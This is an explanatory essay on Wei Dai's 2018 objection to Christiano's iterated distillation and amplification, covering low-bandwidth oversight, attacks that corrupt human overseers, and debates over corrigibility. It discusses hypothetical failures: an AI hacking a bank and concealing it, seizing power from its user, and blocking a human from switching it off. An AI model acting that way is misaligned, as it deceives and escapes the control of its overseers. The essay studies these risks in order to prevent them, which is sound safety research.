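# Wei Dai's 2018 objection to iterated amplification: "Can corrigibility be learned safely?"

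## What was Christiano proposing, and why would each overseer see only small pieces?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a plan for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for any person to demonstrate or judge. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed it in a series of blog posts. In the first of two alternating steps, a person works with many copies of the current model to answer questions better than either could alone. In the second, a new model learns to imitate what that group produced. On 1 April 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been discussing the plan with Christiano for at least two years, posted an objection on the forum LessWrong under the title *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. Wei Dai thought that the precautions Christiano wanted would remove the human judgment that the plan relies on. The objection depends on the fact that,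 in the version Christiano then favoured, no human in the system ever looks at much more than a short phrase at a time.

### The training loop

To train a model, a developer needs some way to tell good behaviour from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the task to judge it. Developers then tend to use a proxy. If they reward a system for user-reported satisfaction, it may learn to make things look better than they are or to manipulate the users. Imitating a human expert is safer, but imitation alone gives a system no better than the expert. Ajeya Cotra's guest post on Christiano's blog, *Iterated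 Distillation and Amplification*, presents IDA as a way to avoid that trade-off.

Suppose a person, H, wants to know which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H is the overseer, who answers questions and breaks tasks down, and has a model, X, to help. At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers whatever H can manage unaided. X trains on those answers and learns to answer the easy questions. In the next round H asks copies of X how useful each design would be, what each would cost and what might go wrong, then reads the replies and decides how to weigh them. H and the copies together make up the amplified system, Amplify(H, X). During distillation, X trains to give this system's answer in one step, without helpers. H now has better helpers and can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

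The imitation step is needed because the amplified system is slow and uses a lot of compute, and stacking one on another would multiply the compute needed at every level. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of H while using only the compute of a single model. Cotra compared the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a search procedure calls a neural network many times to find better moves and the network then trains to predict what the search chose. An important difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas nothing outside the IDA loop defines a good answer, and the goal exists only in how H picks sub-questions and combines the replies.

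Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. It learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, and needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions instead of tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for H, and they said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. The results support the claim that the loop can be stable, but provide very little evidence about what a human overseer would pass on through it.

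### Why corrigibility rather than values

For the final model to be safe, some good property of H has to survive every round. Cotra called this property alignment, which Christiano uses to mean trying to do what the operator wants, so an aligned model can still make honest mistakes. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that it makes little sense to talk of "preserving" alignment. A spam filter is aligned as long as all it can do is filter messages, but that doesn't show that a successor with larger tasks and more options would be aligned. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the post that Cotra had left out the scheme's central idea, which is that each model should learn from H to be corrigible. Wei Dai described this as trying to be helpful to the user and to keep the user in control. In *The limits of corrigibility*, posted that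 April, Armstrong accepted that this had been left out, but he doubted that a strong form of corrigibility could avoid the problem of working out human values.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) described wanting an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right system, corrects mistakes with him, keeps him informed and leaves him in effective control of his resources. He worried that the obvious alternative, an AI that learns human values and pursues them, would be fragile. If a system cooperates only because cooperation serves the long-term values it has learned, a slight difference between those values and the overseer's makes the two adversaries and gives the system a reason to resist correction.

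Getting the values right would not make such a system corrigible either. In the thread under Wei Dai's post, Christiano gave the example of an AI that effectively optimizes a person's long-term values, working from an indirect definition of them. It would probably take power away from that person in the short term, to expand faster and to protect them, so he would call it aligned but not corrigible.

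An AI that attends to what the overseer wants right now avoids this conflict. It switches off when someone presses the off button because that is what the person wants. Christiano thought an AI could predict this, and that people object to being deceived, without a very accurate model of human preferences. Wei Dai gave the same motivation for corrigibility, that it may be easier to learn than values and may tolerate larger errors, but added that this "may well be a mirage".

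Christiano expressed this tolerance for error in his claim that corrigible systems lie in a "basin of attraction" towards good outcomes. In general, an agent will prefer to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. A range of nearby starting points therefore leads to the same outcome. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. He relied on this claim for amplification in particular, arguing that a group's values may drift as it grows, but that the group will keep working to correct the drift as long as it remains corrigible.

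The argument is attractive but, as Christiano acknowledged, informal. It addresses errors in what the agent believes the overseer wants, but does much less for errors in the disposition to defer, because that disposition is what corrects the other errors. Christiano also conceded that if a system has to learn corrigible reasoning, the learning itself can fail. In the 2018 thread he still listed working out "whether and in what sense" corrigibility creates such a basin as an unfinished step, between reliably avoiding incorrigible behaviour and making systems competent enough to be inside the basin. A great deal therefore depends on H being corrigible from the start and staying that way on every question H receives.

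### Attacks, and the move to very small inputs

People do not behave well on every possible input. Some failures are random, such as the urge to wreck everything that Christiano imagined he might feel on one day in a million. A large group of copies can handle that, because it will rarely contain more than one such member at a time. Christiano used the word "attack" for a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively. A large group is no safer against attacks than a single copy, because an argument that persuades one copy of a person to sabotage the work will also persuade the others.

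Adding more overseers may make things worse. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that an overseer compromised by an attack can try to pass it on to the others. The attack might arrive in the original question or arise by chance inside the system, and the more copies take part, the more likely it is that one of them goes wrong. His other examples of attacks were blackmail and the human equivalent of an adversarial example, an input built to trigger an error.

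Earlier versions of the plan did not deal with this. In March 2016 Wei Dai described the first agent as something like an uploaded human with one day of subjective time, who has to write down any thoughts worth saving before a reset, and Christiano did not object. Security amplification, which means combining corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member, came in October 2016. Many readers kept the older picture, and Wei Dai later wished that Christiano had published a warning in big letters telling them to throw out their old intuitions.

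Saunders called the two versions high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day, may read as much of the input as time allows, and mainly needs to be trying to help. Under low-bandwidth oversight, the person may only see inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the question and the replies to sub-questions, although the overseer can pass material to other copies without looking at it. Based on numbers Christiano had suggested, Saunders estimated that the set would contain between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ inputs. That is equivalent to between 10 and 38 words of typical English, or 2 to 7 words if any combination from a 10,000-word vocabulary is possible. For images, it is equivalent to between 6 and 24 pixels in coarse shades of grey.

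With a set that small, one could in principle record the human's response to every input and replace the human with a lookup table. This makes low-bandwidth oversight easier to check for attacks. As Saunders noted, it also means that anyone who doubts that a large assembly of lookup tables could do a task should doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Christiano did not rule out securing the high-bandwidth version by other means, but Saunders understood him to think that small inputs were the most likely solution.

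### How the small pieces are supposed to give security

The proposal uses meta-execution, which answers a question by splitting it into many small sub-questions, so that no one handles anything as complex as the whole. Overseers exchange messages that contain pointers to other messages, and they can pass on a pointer without opening it. For example, if the question is whether some event helped cause the Great Depression, one overseer might ask "when did [a] happen?", where [a] points to a description of the event. Whoever answers doesn't need to know that the larger question is about the Depression.

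For this to help, the pieces must be simpler than the whole in a sense that has something to do with danger. Christiano's proposal was to imagine asking him for a query at random. He would draw on a mixture of harmless strategies, such as typing a random string or asking about something in his own life. Half of the time he would do something more roundabout: think of a random query, work on answering it, and return one of the sub-queries that came up. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this procedure produces the query Q. The complexity of Q is then

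k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

which is a number of bits if the logarithm is to base 2. Everyday questions have a low k. A long and carefully built piece of manipulation should have a very high one, since hardly anybody would hit on it by chance.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single human, and k⁰ the level below which queries are too simple to break down further. Christiano hoped that k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ. In that case the group can keep splitting any query as complex as kᴬ until every piece falls below kᴬ, where by definition there are no attacks. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than kᴬ. The simplest attack on a group made of such groups is more complex still, and he hoped that after enough rounds no attack of feasible complexity would remain.

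Splitting a query does not lower k automatically. Suppose each query has N sub-queries, and that Q′ is a sub-query which several larger queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on have in common. The random procedure takes the roundabout route half of the time, lands on a given Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and picks Q′ from among its pieces with probability 1/N. Adding up the routes gives

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

So Q′ is simpler than the query it came from whenever that query makes up less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the queries that might have led to Q′. With N = 16 the fraction is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each sub-query has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original. If "when did [a] happen?" could equally well have come from 32 different questions, k stays the same, and if it could have come from a thousand, k falls by about 5 bits.

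The argument therefore depends on each overseer's ignorance, which is not just a side effect of short messages. If an overseer could guess the original question from their piece, the inequality would not guarantee that the piece was any simpler. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected a better one to replace it. He also had to assume that a group whose members are all corrigible is itself corrigible, and he knew of ways that could fail.

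His estimate of kᴬ came from intuition about a search he had not run. One person writing a query every 30 seconds through a working year produces about 200,000 queries, and ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team of ten could test the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He would have been surprised if the search turned up an attack on a careful overseer, such as an AI researcher briefed on all the known problems. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries (roughly 27 bits on the complexity scale) containing no attack and quite unsafe at 10³⁰ (roughly 100 bits), but he did not know where in between the attacks would begin.

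The drawback is what Christiano called an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion or so most common queries. Even a billion is ten times the number he felt fairly safe about. Such overseers can't use skills that people can apply only to a whole input, such as translation, but Christiano proposed to keep breaking tasks down anyway. He accepted that the resulting group would never solve some problems that individual humans can, because it would lack the knowledge, and hoped it could learn to consult outside sources instead, including human experts.

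Christiano required that the impoverished overseer remain universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily smart without getting stuck at some level. He treated whether this is possible as an open question, tied to the search for a small core of reasoning. Cotra had stated a similar requirement for human experts, that at least some of them could eventually solve any problem given capable assistants and unlimited memory and time. Under low-bandwidth oversight, the same must be true of a person who only ever sees a small piece of the problem.

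## Does an overseer who sees only fragments stop being corrigible?

Christiano had already accepted that an overseer who sees only fragments would lose skills such as translation, which he treated as a loss of competence. In his post of 1 April 2018, Wei Dai argued that corrigibility is the same kind of skill. If so, showing the overseer only fragments to protect it from attack also removes the corrigibility that the final model was supposed to copy.

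### The argument from translation

The argument in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* has four premises:

1. Translators can't inspect most of what they know. The knowledge may sit in something like the connection weights deep inside a neural network, and a person can only use it when given the kind of input that network learned from, which is whole sentences with their context.
2. Being helpful and keeping a user in control is a similar skill. People apply it while they think about what a request means and turn it into smaller tasks, and it relies on a model of other people and on judgment that they can't put fully into words.
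3. An overseer who sees only small pieces never gets to use this skill, and so becomes too literal.
4. Learning the skill later from outside humans meets the same dilemma. Large pieces risk corrupting the teacher, in which case the system learns a corrupted version, and small pieces lose the information.

Wei Dai supported the second premise by describing what being corrigible seemed to involve from the inside. In this account, a person builds a model of the user from all available information and a general sense of what people are like, then uses it to work out what the request means. The person then looks for a course of action that balances the request as stated against the user's morals and values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. This is one person's introspection about a process that introspection mostly can't reach, so the premise depends heavily on the analogy with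 translation.

The worry about literalness arises because ordinary language is ambiguous. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence has two meanings. An overseer in that position would misread a request without realizing it should ask for clarification.

The fourth premise is a reply to Christiano's suggestion that the system could make up for lost skills by consulting outside sources. Wei Dai agreed that a sufficiently amplified system could study texts, recordings and people's answers to find out what "being helpful" involves. But the less amplified agents would have contributed only literal-minded work up to that point, and Wei Dai didn't see why a developer shouldn't train an ordinary model on the same sources. The outside humans would also be as open to attack as the overseer. When a commenter asked how large a piece has to be before it becomes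 dangerous, Christiano replied that an input might be considered safe for many reasons, and that simplicity was the one he had suggested relying on. The dilemma therefore depends on the assumption that nothing else can make large inputs safe.

Wei Dai concluded that an AI can't safely learn corrigibility, "at least not in a way that's clear to me". He hadn't found a safe method, which doesn't prove that none exists.

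### When a harmful mistake counts as incorrigible

In the comments, Wei Dai offered a test case in which a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know the user would think this wrong. This is a clear failure of corrigibility in the post's sense, and an overseer with a poor model of the user would find it hard to avoid.

Christiano did not consider the hack incorrigible. He called it a failure of competence that was probably easy to avoid and not nearly severe enough to take the system out of the basin of attraction. It would have been incorrigible if the AI had hidden the hack to avoid correction by the user, or had cut back the usual ways of informing people and getting their feedback.

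Christiano drew the line there because the incorrigible versions require the AI to do something extra, which he thought training could plausibly prevent. No training can ensure that an AI knows every moral view its user holds. *Corrigibility* had discussed an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that such behaviour only looks easy to recognize from a human point of view. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is objectively easier than inventing a strategic deception, so an AI capable of the deception should also be capable of the judgment, at least in situations like those it trained on.

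Saunders proposed separate names to distinguish the two kinds of failure. A system has "intent corrigibility" if it does not optimize for bad outcomes, and "consequence corrigibility" if it is competent enough that its actions actually leave the user in control. Suppose the user has no objection to robbing the bank but does not want to go to jail. If the AI underestimates the police and the user is arrested, the user has lost control even though the AI did not intend this.

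As Saunders understood the plan, IDA needs a worst-case guarantee of intent corrigibility. For consequence corrigibility, the plan is only to perform well on average, as part of general competence, since no reasoner with limited resources could guarantee more. He thought that overseers with large inputs might be competent but fail on intent, while overseers with very small inputs might have the right intent but lack the competence to keep the user in control. He was unsure whether any input size in between would do well enough on both.

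But Saunders disagreed with Christiano and classed the original bank case as a failure of intent. In his reading, the AI formed an approximate model of the user's morals and optimized it too hard, producing a plan that did well by the model but badly by the user's real standards. To avoid this, the AI would need to know that optimizing an approximation can go wrong, but not much about the user, and it should have asked clarifying questions. Both men found the distinction useful but classified its main example differently, which suggests that the boundary was not yet clear enough to support a worst-case guarantee.

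Another commenter, Liam Donovan, doubted that overseers with small inputs could secure even good intent. He argued that early in training, when no overseer has any context and the system as a whole isn't very capable, the system might reward actions that a person looking at the whole would immediately recognize as deceptive. A respondent distinguished two reasons an AI might choose to punch a human. It might put the wrong weights on many features of an action, or it might put a high value on one particular feature, namely that the punch stops the human from switching it off. The respondent hoped to rule out only the second, by finding the process that had led the system to value that feature.

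Donovan had no concrete example and said his intuition might be mistaken. But there is still a gap in Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, as his objection shows. The reply assumes that whoever judges the plan has a description of it, and under low-bandwidth oversight no single human has one. Donovan suggested an experiment in which a malicious expert recommends deceptive actions to an agent in a simulated environment, and overseers without context have to catch every one. There were no plans to run it.

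### How good intentions can still go wrong

Even on Christiano's narrower definition, an overseer needs more than the wish to help. Suppose an overseer deciding what to do splits the question into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" Christiano regarded the second question as a source of incorrigible optimization, meaning a search for the best action that can favour misleading or disempowering the user even though each step looks innocent.

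Saunders explained how this could happen. Let V be the user's real values and V* the approximation of them given in answer to the first question. If whoever answers the second question has a better model of the user than the one used for the first, they can predict that the user would object to an AI that maximizes V*. The user's correction would lower the score on V*, so the plan that scores best on V* is to keep the user from finding out. Saunders asked whether the danger would disappear if both questions used the same model, or if the system optimized only mildly. Christiano thought the question would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild optimization.

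Christiano recommended treating V* as only a best guess about the user's values and asking, given that guess, "what should I do?" An agent that does this has a reason to check with the user before it acts, because it gains from finding out whether V* is correct, whereas an agent that follows the best policy according to V* does not. Wei Dai had assumed that choosing the best policy according to V* already allowed for uncertainty about values, and guessed that more than 80% of Christiano's readers had misunderstood the passage too.

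Christiano added that, besides uncertainty, the system needs to represent the fact that V* is supposed to be the user's values. Otherwise it can't tell what would count as evidence about them. As it reasons backwards from V* to a plan, it must also watch for bad steps, such as preventing a "meddlesome human" from stopping it. He applied the same standard to trivial tasks such as making the user some toast. An overseer should ask for the fastest way to do this corrigibly, rather than just the fastest way, or ask for a method and its pros and cons, worked out at the same time.

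This helps answer Wei Dai's question of how an aligned overseer could train an unaligned AI if the overseer, given enough time, might make the same mistakes. Christiano replied that a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned, and so can a long computation that one aligned person sets up. It isn't enough for H to mean well, and he thought researchers still had to work out what else to require of H. He expected that doing everything corrigibly would require a larger group of overseers for the same performance, but hoped the effect on the final model would be small. He also admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

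This partly weakens and partly supports Wei Dai's objection. A warning against certain kinds of question is short enough to teach to an overseer who sees very little. But recognizing that an innocent-looking fragment belongs to a forbidden kind of search may require context that the overseer lacks.

### What each side conceded

After these exchanges, Wei Dai wrote that the post was based on a serious misunderstanding of what Christiano meant by "corrigible". Wei Dai offered to publish a correction and asked Christiano to complete the sentence explaining what the word "actually means". Wei Dai defended the original reading by pointing to the list in *Corrigibility*, which includes helping people clarify their preferences and remain in effective control of their resources. Both seem to require something close to a human's ability to model the user.

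Christiano replied that he had meant help to the best of the system's abilities, with no minimum level. He agreed that his post had been unclear. He added that even this description wasn't exactly right and that he had no simple definition. He called Wei Dai's post a reasonable response to his public writing and a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess at the time about how amplification could work. Wei Dai's post now opens with a note that its use of "corrigibility" isn't quite the same as Christiano's.

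The word "aligned" caused similar trouble. Wei Dai asked about an AI that commits "mindcrime" (harming minds that exist only inside its own computations) because it hasn't learned that the user would object. Christiano considered such an AI aligned, since it is trying to do what the user wants but makes a moral error. He did not consider an AI aligned if it plots to kill everyone and hides the plan because it knows people don't want this. In a short post on 7 April 2018, he gave the example of an aligned assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

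Wei Dai doubted that the distinction would hold for larger errors, because an AI that gets the user's values badly enough wrong no longer seems to be "trying" in any useful sense. He suggested a more formal alternative, which was to call an AI "X% aligned" if with infinite computing power it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically feasible. Christiano, who had no formal definition of his own, objected that this one doesn't cover how an AI behaves with the computing power it actually has, when imperfect models of humans matter a great deal.

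Christiano's initial intuition, using his informal definitions, was that corrigibility implies alignment but not the reverse. An AI that keeps people informed and in control because they want this is already trying to do what they want. But an aligned AI may not be corrigible, as in his example of the AI that takes power from a person to serve that person's long-term values. Christiano later concluded that neither property implies the other. A user might prefer an incorrigible AI, for instance so that other people can predict its behaviour, and an AI that knows this can't be both corrigible and aligned.

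Wei Dai also objected to Christiano's use of the word "alignment". He pointed out that MIRI used it for a much larger set of problems, so readers would expect an "approach to alignment" to solve more than Christiano intended. Christiano had adopted the term after an email discussion started by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and thought the narrower problem needed a name. Bensinger's own definition was in between. He thought an aligned system should fail gracefully, so that a moral error by its developers doesn't automatically cause a catastrophe. Wei Dai also objected that the narrow definition made the excluded problems sound less urgent, and Christiano agreed that he shouldn't have used a definition to rank research. By a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was saying "intent alignment" when he meant the narrower property.

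The new definitions don't affect the first premise, since Christiano had never disputed that people have skills they can use only on whole inputs. They answer much of the second premise, because if being corrigible mainly means not working against the user's control, an overseer can do it with a crude model of the user. The third premise still holds as a claim about competence. Christiano agreed that reliably detecting ambiguities and errors is "out of reach for a small core of reasoning", and he thought Wei Dai's concerns applied mainly to the last step of his own plan, making the system competent enough. The fourth premise also still holds, because he expected the system to gain that competence partly by querying the world, and the redefinition doesn't make those queries any safer.

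IDA might still produce an AI that means well but understands people too poorly to be safe. How much this matters depends on how often such an AI would cause a disaster.

### Are well-meant catastrophes rare?

The commenter zhukeepa thought they would be common. He called an AI "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its user would consider an action high-impact, the AI classifies it correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. An AI without this ability will fail to consult the user in some of the cases where consulting matters most. In zhukeepa's view, learning it requires the user's own concepts, which are often tacit. He described a friend who brought slips of paper with clever replies to dates and read from them when stuck. It was easy to tell the friend to stop, but hard to explain what was wrong in a way that would prevent similar mistakes. He was uneasy about filtering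 human judgment through many well-intentioned assistants like this friend.

Christiano thought such examples showed that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but not that an AI must share it to be safe. He listed seven errors that he would not call alignment problems. In one, an AI makes a binding agreement with a competitor that its users would eventually regret. In another, it gives in to someone who threatens to blow up the world. He argued that people will face these problems whether or not they build AI. zhukeepa had mentally classified all seven as alignment failures and expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would, by default, make some mistake of that sort.

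zhukeepa's minimum requirement was that the AI should ask first, and Christiano thought that this was mostly achievable through simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources. It takes little philosophical skill to notice that a permanently binding agreement is a big deal, even if it takes a great deal to tell which agreements are good. He felt that zhukeepa was imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways and "implausibly dumb in others", worse than existing machine learning systems at predicting which cases a person would consider potentially catastrophic.

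Wei Dai asked why that was implausible. Nobody had yet shown that humans acting on small inputs could learn to do everything, and even if they could, some abilities might need many more rounds of amplification than others. The plan also depends on both splitting tasks and training models, so a weakness in either would carry over to the final AI. Wei Dai argued that an AI worse than a typical human at modelling its user would either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano replied that modelling the user is only one of many factors in how dangerous an assistant is. He also saw no clear reason why a human-level AI trained this way would be worse at modelling its user, since that would depend mostly on the model's capacity and how the model used that capacity.

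Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about whether such an AI would know its own limits. Christiano said that it could admit ignorance or hand a question to some other process. Wei Dai doubted that an overseer who had improvised a way of learning values, with no theory behind it, could tell when the method was failing. Christiano agreed that recognizing one's own errors may be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a systematic error such as overconfidence. He accepted that the plan might lead to a world where "potentially-dangerous misunderstandings are more common". He wanted an AI that could discuss this risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limited abilities.

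Christiano eventually traced the dispute with zhukeepa to different estimates of how often a well-meaning AI makes a subtle but catastrophic mistake. He thought such mistakes were quite rare, and that most of the cases he could see were like accidentally starting a nuclear war, where thinking more like a human wouldn't help much. He asked zhukeepa for examples, and Wei Dai later described some candidates. AIs might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, offer them options more addictive than any video game, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. These are harder for Christiano's position than a binding agreement, because the damage could build up without any single step that a simple rule about irreversibility would flag.

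## Can a system built from small pieces regain the abilities it loses?

Christiano did not expect small pieces of reasoning to contain much understanding of people, but he hoped the system would acquire it as it grew. In the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he said he wanted a core of reasoning that never starts to optimize incorrigibly as amplification enlarges it, and that becomes more competent, including at modelling the user, noticing ambiguity and judging when to ask before acting. He was not optimistic about finding a core that was already good at these things.

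In *Universality and security amplification*, the post that Wei Dai was answering, Christiano described such a core as a set of simple questions. Consulting a lookup table of human answers to them enough times would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Some core must exist if humans are universal, since it could include every question a person can articulate in a lifetime. Finding a small one is much harder, and Christiano thought it would require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification worked well, he thought it was equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people.

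Saunders asked what many amplification steps would add that a few would not. Christiano said the only difference was more computation and more data. The core would fail at the hard tasks both on its own and after a few steps, and it would probably have to query the world. The system can therefore regain a lost ability only through longer chains of the same simple steps or through outside information. Wei Dai had already argued that outside information brings back the original dilemma, so much of the later discussion was about the chains.

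### Human transistors

Saunders hoped that preparing overseers in advance would help. An overseer sees little information and has little time when answering a query, but developers can spend as long as they like preparing the overseer. They could train overseers in AI safety and write an "overseer's manual", with a checklist for behaving corrigibly and advice on how small queries can mislead. They could also have red teams search for queries that cause mistakes. Saunders thought the preparation should be safe, because people would do it under normal circumstances, and it would only have to cover a finite set of queries.

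He added that overseers might only need to understand corrigibility well enough for the amount of damage they can do. He thought an agent was somewhat likely to reach that understanding before it became competent enough to cause bad outcomes on purpose. Some narrow skills could be dangerous earlier, and developers would have to avoid training those first.

Wei Dai replied that detecting ambiguity this way seemed as hard as writing an algorithm to do it. Without their natural ability to model other people, overseers would be "human transistors", carrying out mechanical steps in a computation that models the user just as a program would. Researchers who know the steps well enough to teach them could program a computer to carry them out instead. Wei Dai found it hard to think of any training that would differ from telling overseers to execute a hand-coded algorithm.

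Christiano gave two reasons to use amplification anyway, and thought the first was more important. The first is that researchers may be able to write an algorithm that works but is far too slow, for instance because its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Amplification could make it competitive, since the model learns to produce the answer without going through all the steps. Toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues provide some evidence for this. OpenAI said the tasks could be solved with small deductions, such as joining two paths into a longer one, but that assembling all the deductions by hand would take exponential effort. The model learned to solve the tasks directly, with only the small deductions as its training signal.

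But as Wei Dai pointed out, this argument doesn't require a human overseer. The slow algorithm could serve as H, as a hand-written one did in the toy experiments, and another method of approximating that algorithm might work just as well. Christiano agreed that another method would be a fine replacement if it could compete with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error, but he didn't know of one that could.

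Christiano's second reason was that people working on small inputs still have much more expressive power than hand-written code. Saunders gave the example of an overseer who receives a word with pointers to the text on either side, and asks how the sentence would read under each meaning of the word. A program could do this with a dictionary, but if no dictionaries existed, it would be much easier to instruct a person than to write a dictionary. Wei Dai objected that dictionaries do exist and are not very expensive to produce. Christiano answered that the same could be done with grammatical phrases of up to ten words. This example is better because nobody has a dictionary of all such phrases, and a person can usually explain one on request. Ten words is also about what an overseer could see under the strictest limit Saunders had estimated.

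Yudkowsky raised a related worry about alignment in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He didn't see how many small, not very bright agents could together produce a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running AI code they did not understand. He compared this to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't make its restaurant orders reflect their own tastes. By the same reasoning, good intentions in each overseer would not carry over to the group. Christiano replied that he wasn't arguing that a system made of "aligned neurons" must be aligned. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, which is why he required that the core never optimize incorrigibly. His reply therefore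 depends on how well researchers can recognize those pressures.

### Taking one sentence apart

Wei Dai then asked how IDA could match the best machine translator, which had learned from pairs of sentences, if H were an expert translator. The only way Wei Dai knew to do this under low-bandwidth oversight was to have H imitate the machine translator's artificial neurons, ignoring everything H knew about either language. Christiano thought a naive approach would probably work. The overseers would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning and then turn that into the target language, using richer representations as amplification continued. He had tried breaking down many tasks in conversation and found it very hard to get stuck.

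Wei Dai asked for a worked example and chose a sentence for its subtle ambiguity. Its subject is "Some of the undisciplined children in his class", and its predicate is "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano sketched the following procedure, in which each overseer handles pointers to phrases and meanings:

1. Go through the ways of dividing the list of words into two parts, *a* and *b*.
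2. For each division, ask for the most plausible meanings of *a* and of *b*, and how plausible each one is.
3. For every pair of meanings, ask what the two phrases could mean together and how plausible the combination is.

One way to divide the sentence is after "class". The first part is then a noun phrase that refers to *y* and whose use implies *x*. The second is a verb phrase which means that its subject satisfies *w* and whose use implies *z*. Together they mean that *y* satisfies *w*, and they imply *x* and *z*. The overseer who combines the two meanings doesn't need to know what *y* and *w* stand for, though here *y* might be certain children and *w* being unable to sit still. Other overseers judge how plausible the result is. They can ask what would follow if it were true, how likely anyone is to want to say it, and whether a speaker who meant it would have chosen other words. A deeper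 tree could also search large databases to see how common a construction is.

The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places for the first cut. If the overseers keep cutting until only single words remain, there are 1,767,263,190 ways to take it apart. All of them draw on the same 210 phrases, where a phrase is any unbroken run of words at a given position, from a single word to the whole sentence. A tree that works out a phrase again each time it comes up therefore repeats an enormous amount of work, and Christiano described doing the whole tree as exponentially slow. A model that has learned to give the meanings of a phrase directly can skip most of the repetition, which is the kind of speed-up he meant in his first answer to the transistor objection.

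Even a fast tree may not find every meaning. The procedure above leads to the reading that, among the undisciplined children, some couldn't sit still. Christiano took the other reading to be that the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. He said that the overseers would have to go "a lot deeper" to find it, and he wasn't sure they could do so by combining the meanings of the parts. They might need a very large database search that turned up an unusual idiomatic use, or an explicit search for nearby meanings that the writer could have confused with the first one. Such a meaning would start out less plausible, though context or background knowledge might make it more so. He added that he might have missed a grammatical route to this reading, since he hadn't done the full parse.

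This example gives some support to both sides. Christiano's overseers keep a list of possible meanings with a plausibility for each, so they don't have to be as literal as Wei Dai feared. But they can only weigh a meaning that some part of the tree has proposed. A fluent reader may notice a second meaning without deliberately searching for it, which is the kind of ability Wei Dai said small pieces would lose.

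### When the intermediate skill is harder

The procedure also requires explicit knowledge of grammar, idiom and meaning, which Wei Dai saw as a second problem. In 2018, machine learning could already learn to translate, but as far as he knew it couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. If a system has to learn the harder skill before the easier one, it may get stuck even if its core is universal in principle. A developer who trains a translator directly on sentence pairs avoids this problem. This matters because Christiano wanted his method to produce an agent as capable as some known unaligned machine learning algorithm, as Saunders summarized in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

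Christiano accepted this as "a general restriction on iterated amplification". Without it, he said, the problem would be mostly trivial, because the overseers could do whatever research was needed to build an aligned AI and then delegate every decision to that AI. Running the full tree of questions may take an absurd amount of work, but learning all of its subtasks between rounds must not be much harder for the model than learning the original task.

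Wei Dai offered another task that seems to violate this condition, which is predicting some property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would ask for a simulation, and learning to simulate the molecule seems much harder than learning to predict the one property. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks would be to invent it. Christiano replied that the system should find whatever structure lets an ordinary reinforcement learning agent make the prediction, even if that structure is opaque, and that it doesn't have to do quantum mechanics. Developers would then need a separate argument that it is safe to use a rule of thumb that happens to work but has no visible internal structure.

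This answer gives up some of the appeal of building everything from steps that humans understand. Wei Dai asked why, in that case, the overseer shouldn't train auxiliary models on measurements of molecules and consult them in the next round. Christiano said the plan could end up looking like this, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. He added that amplification would probably still need to replicate or verify most of the reasoning such a model does implicitly, because otherwise no one could oversee it properly. That requirement brings the difficulty back, since a system that can't learn a skill explicitly may not be able to check a model that has learned it implicitly.

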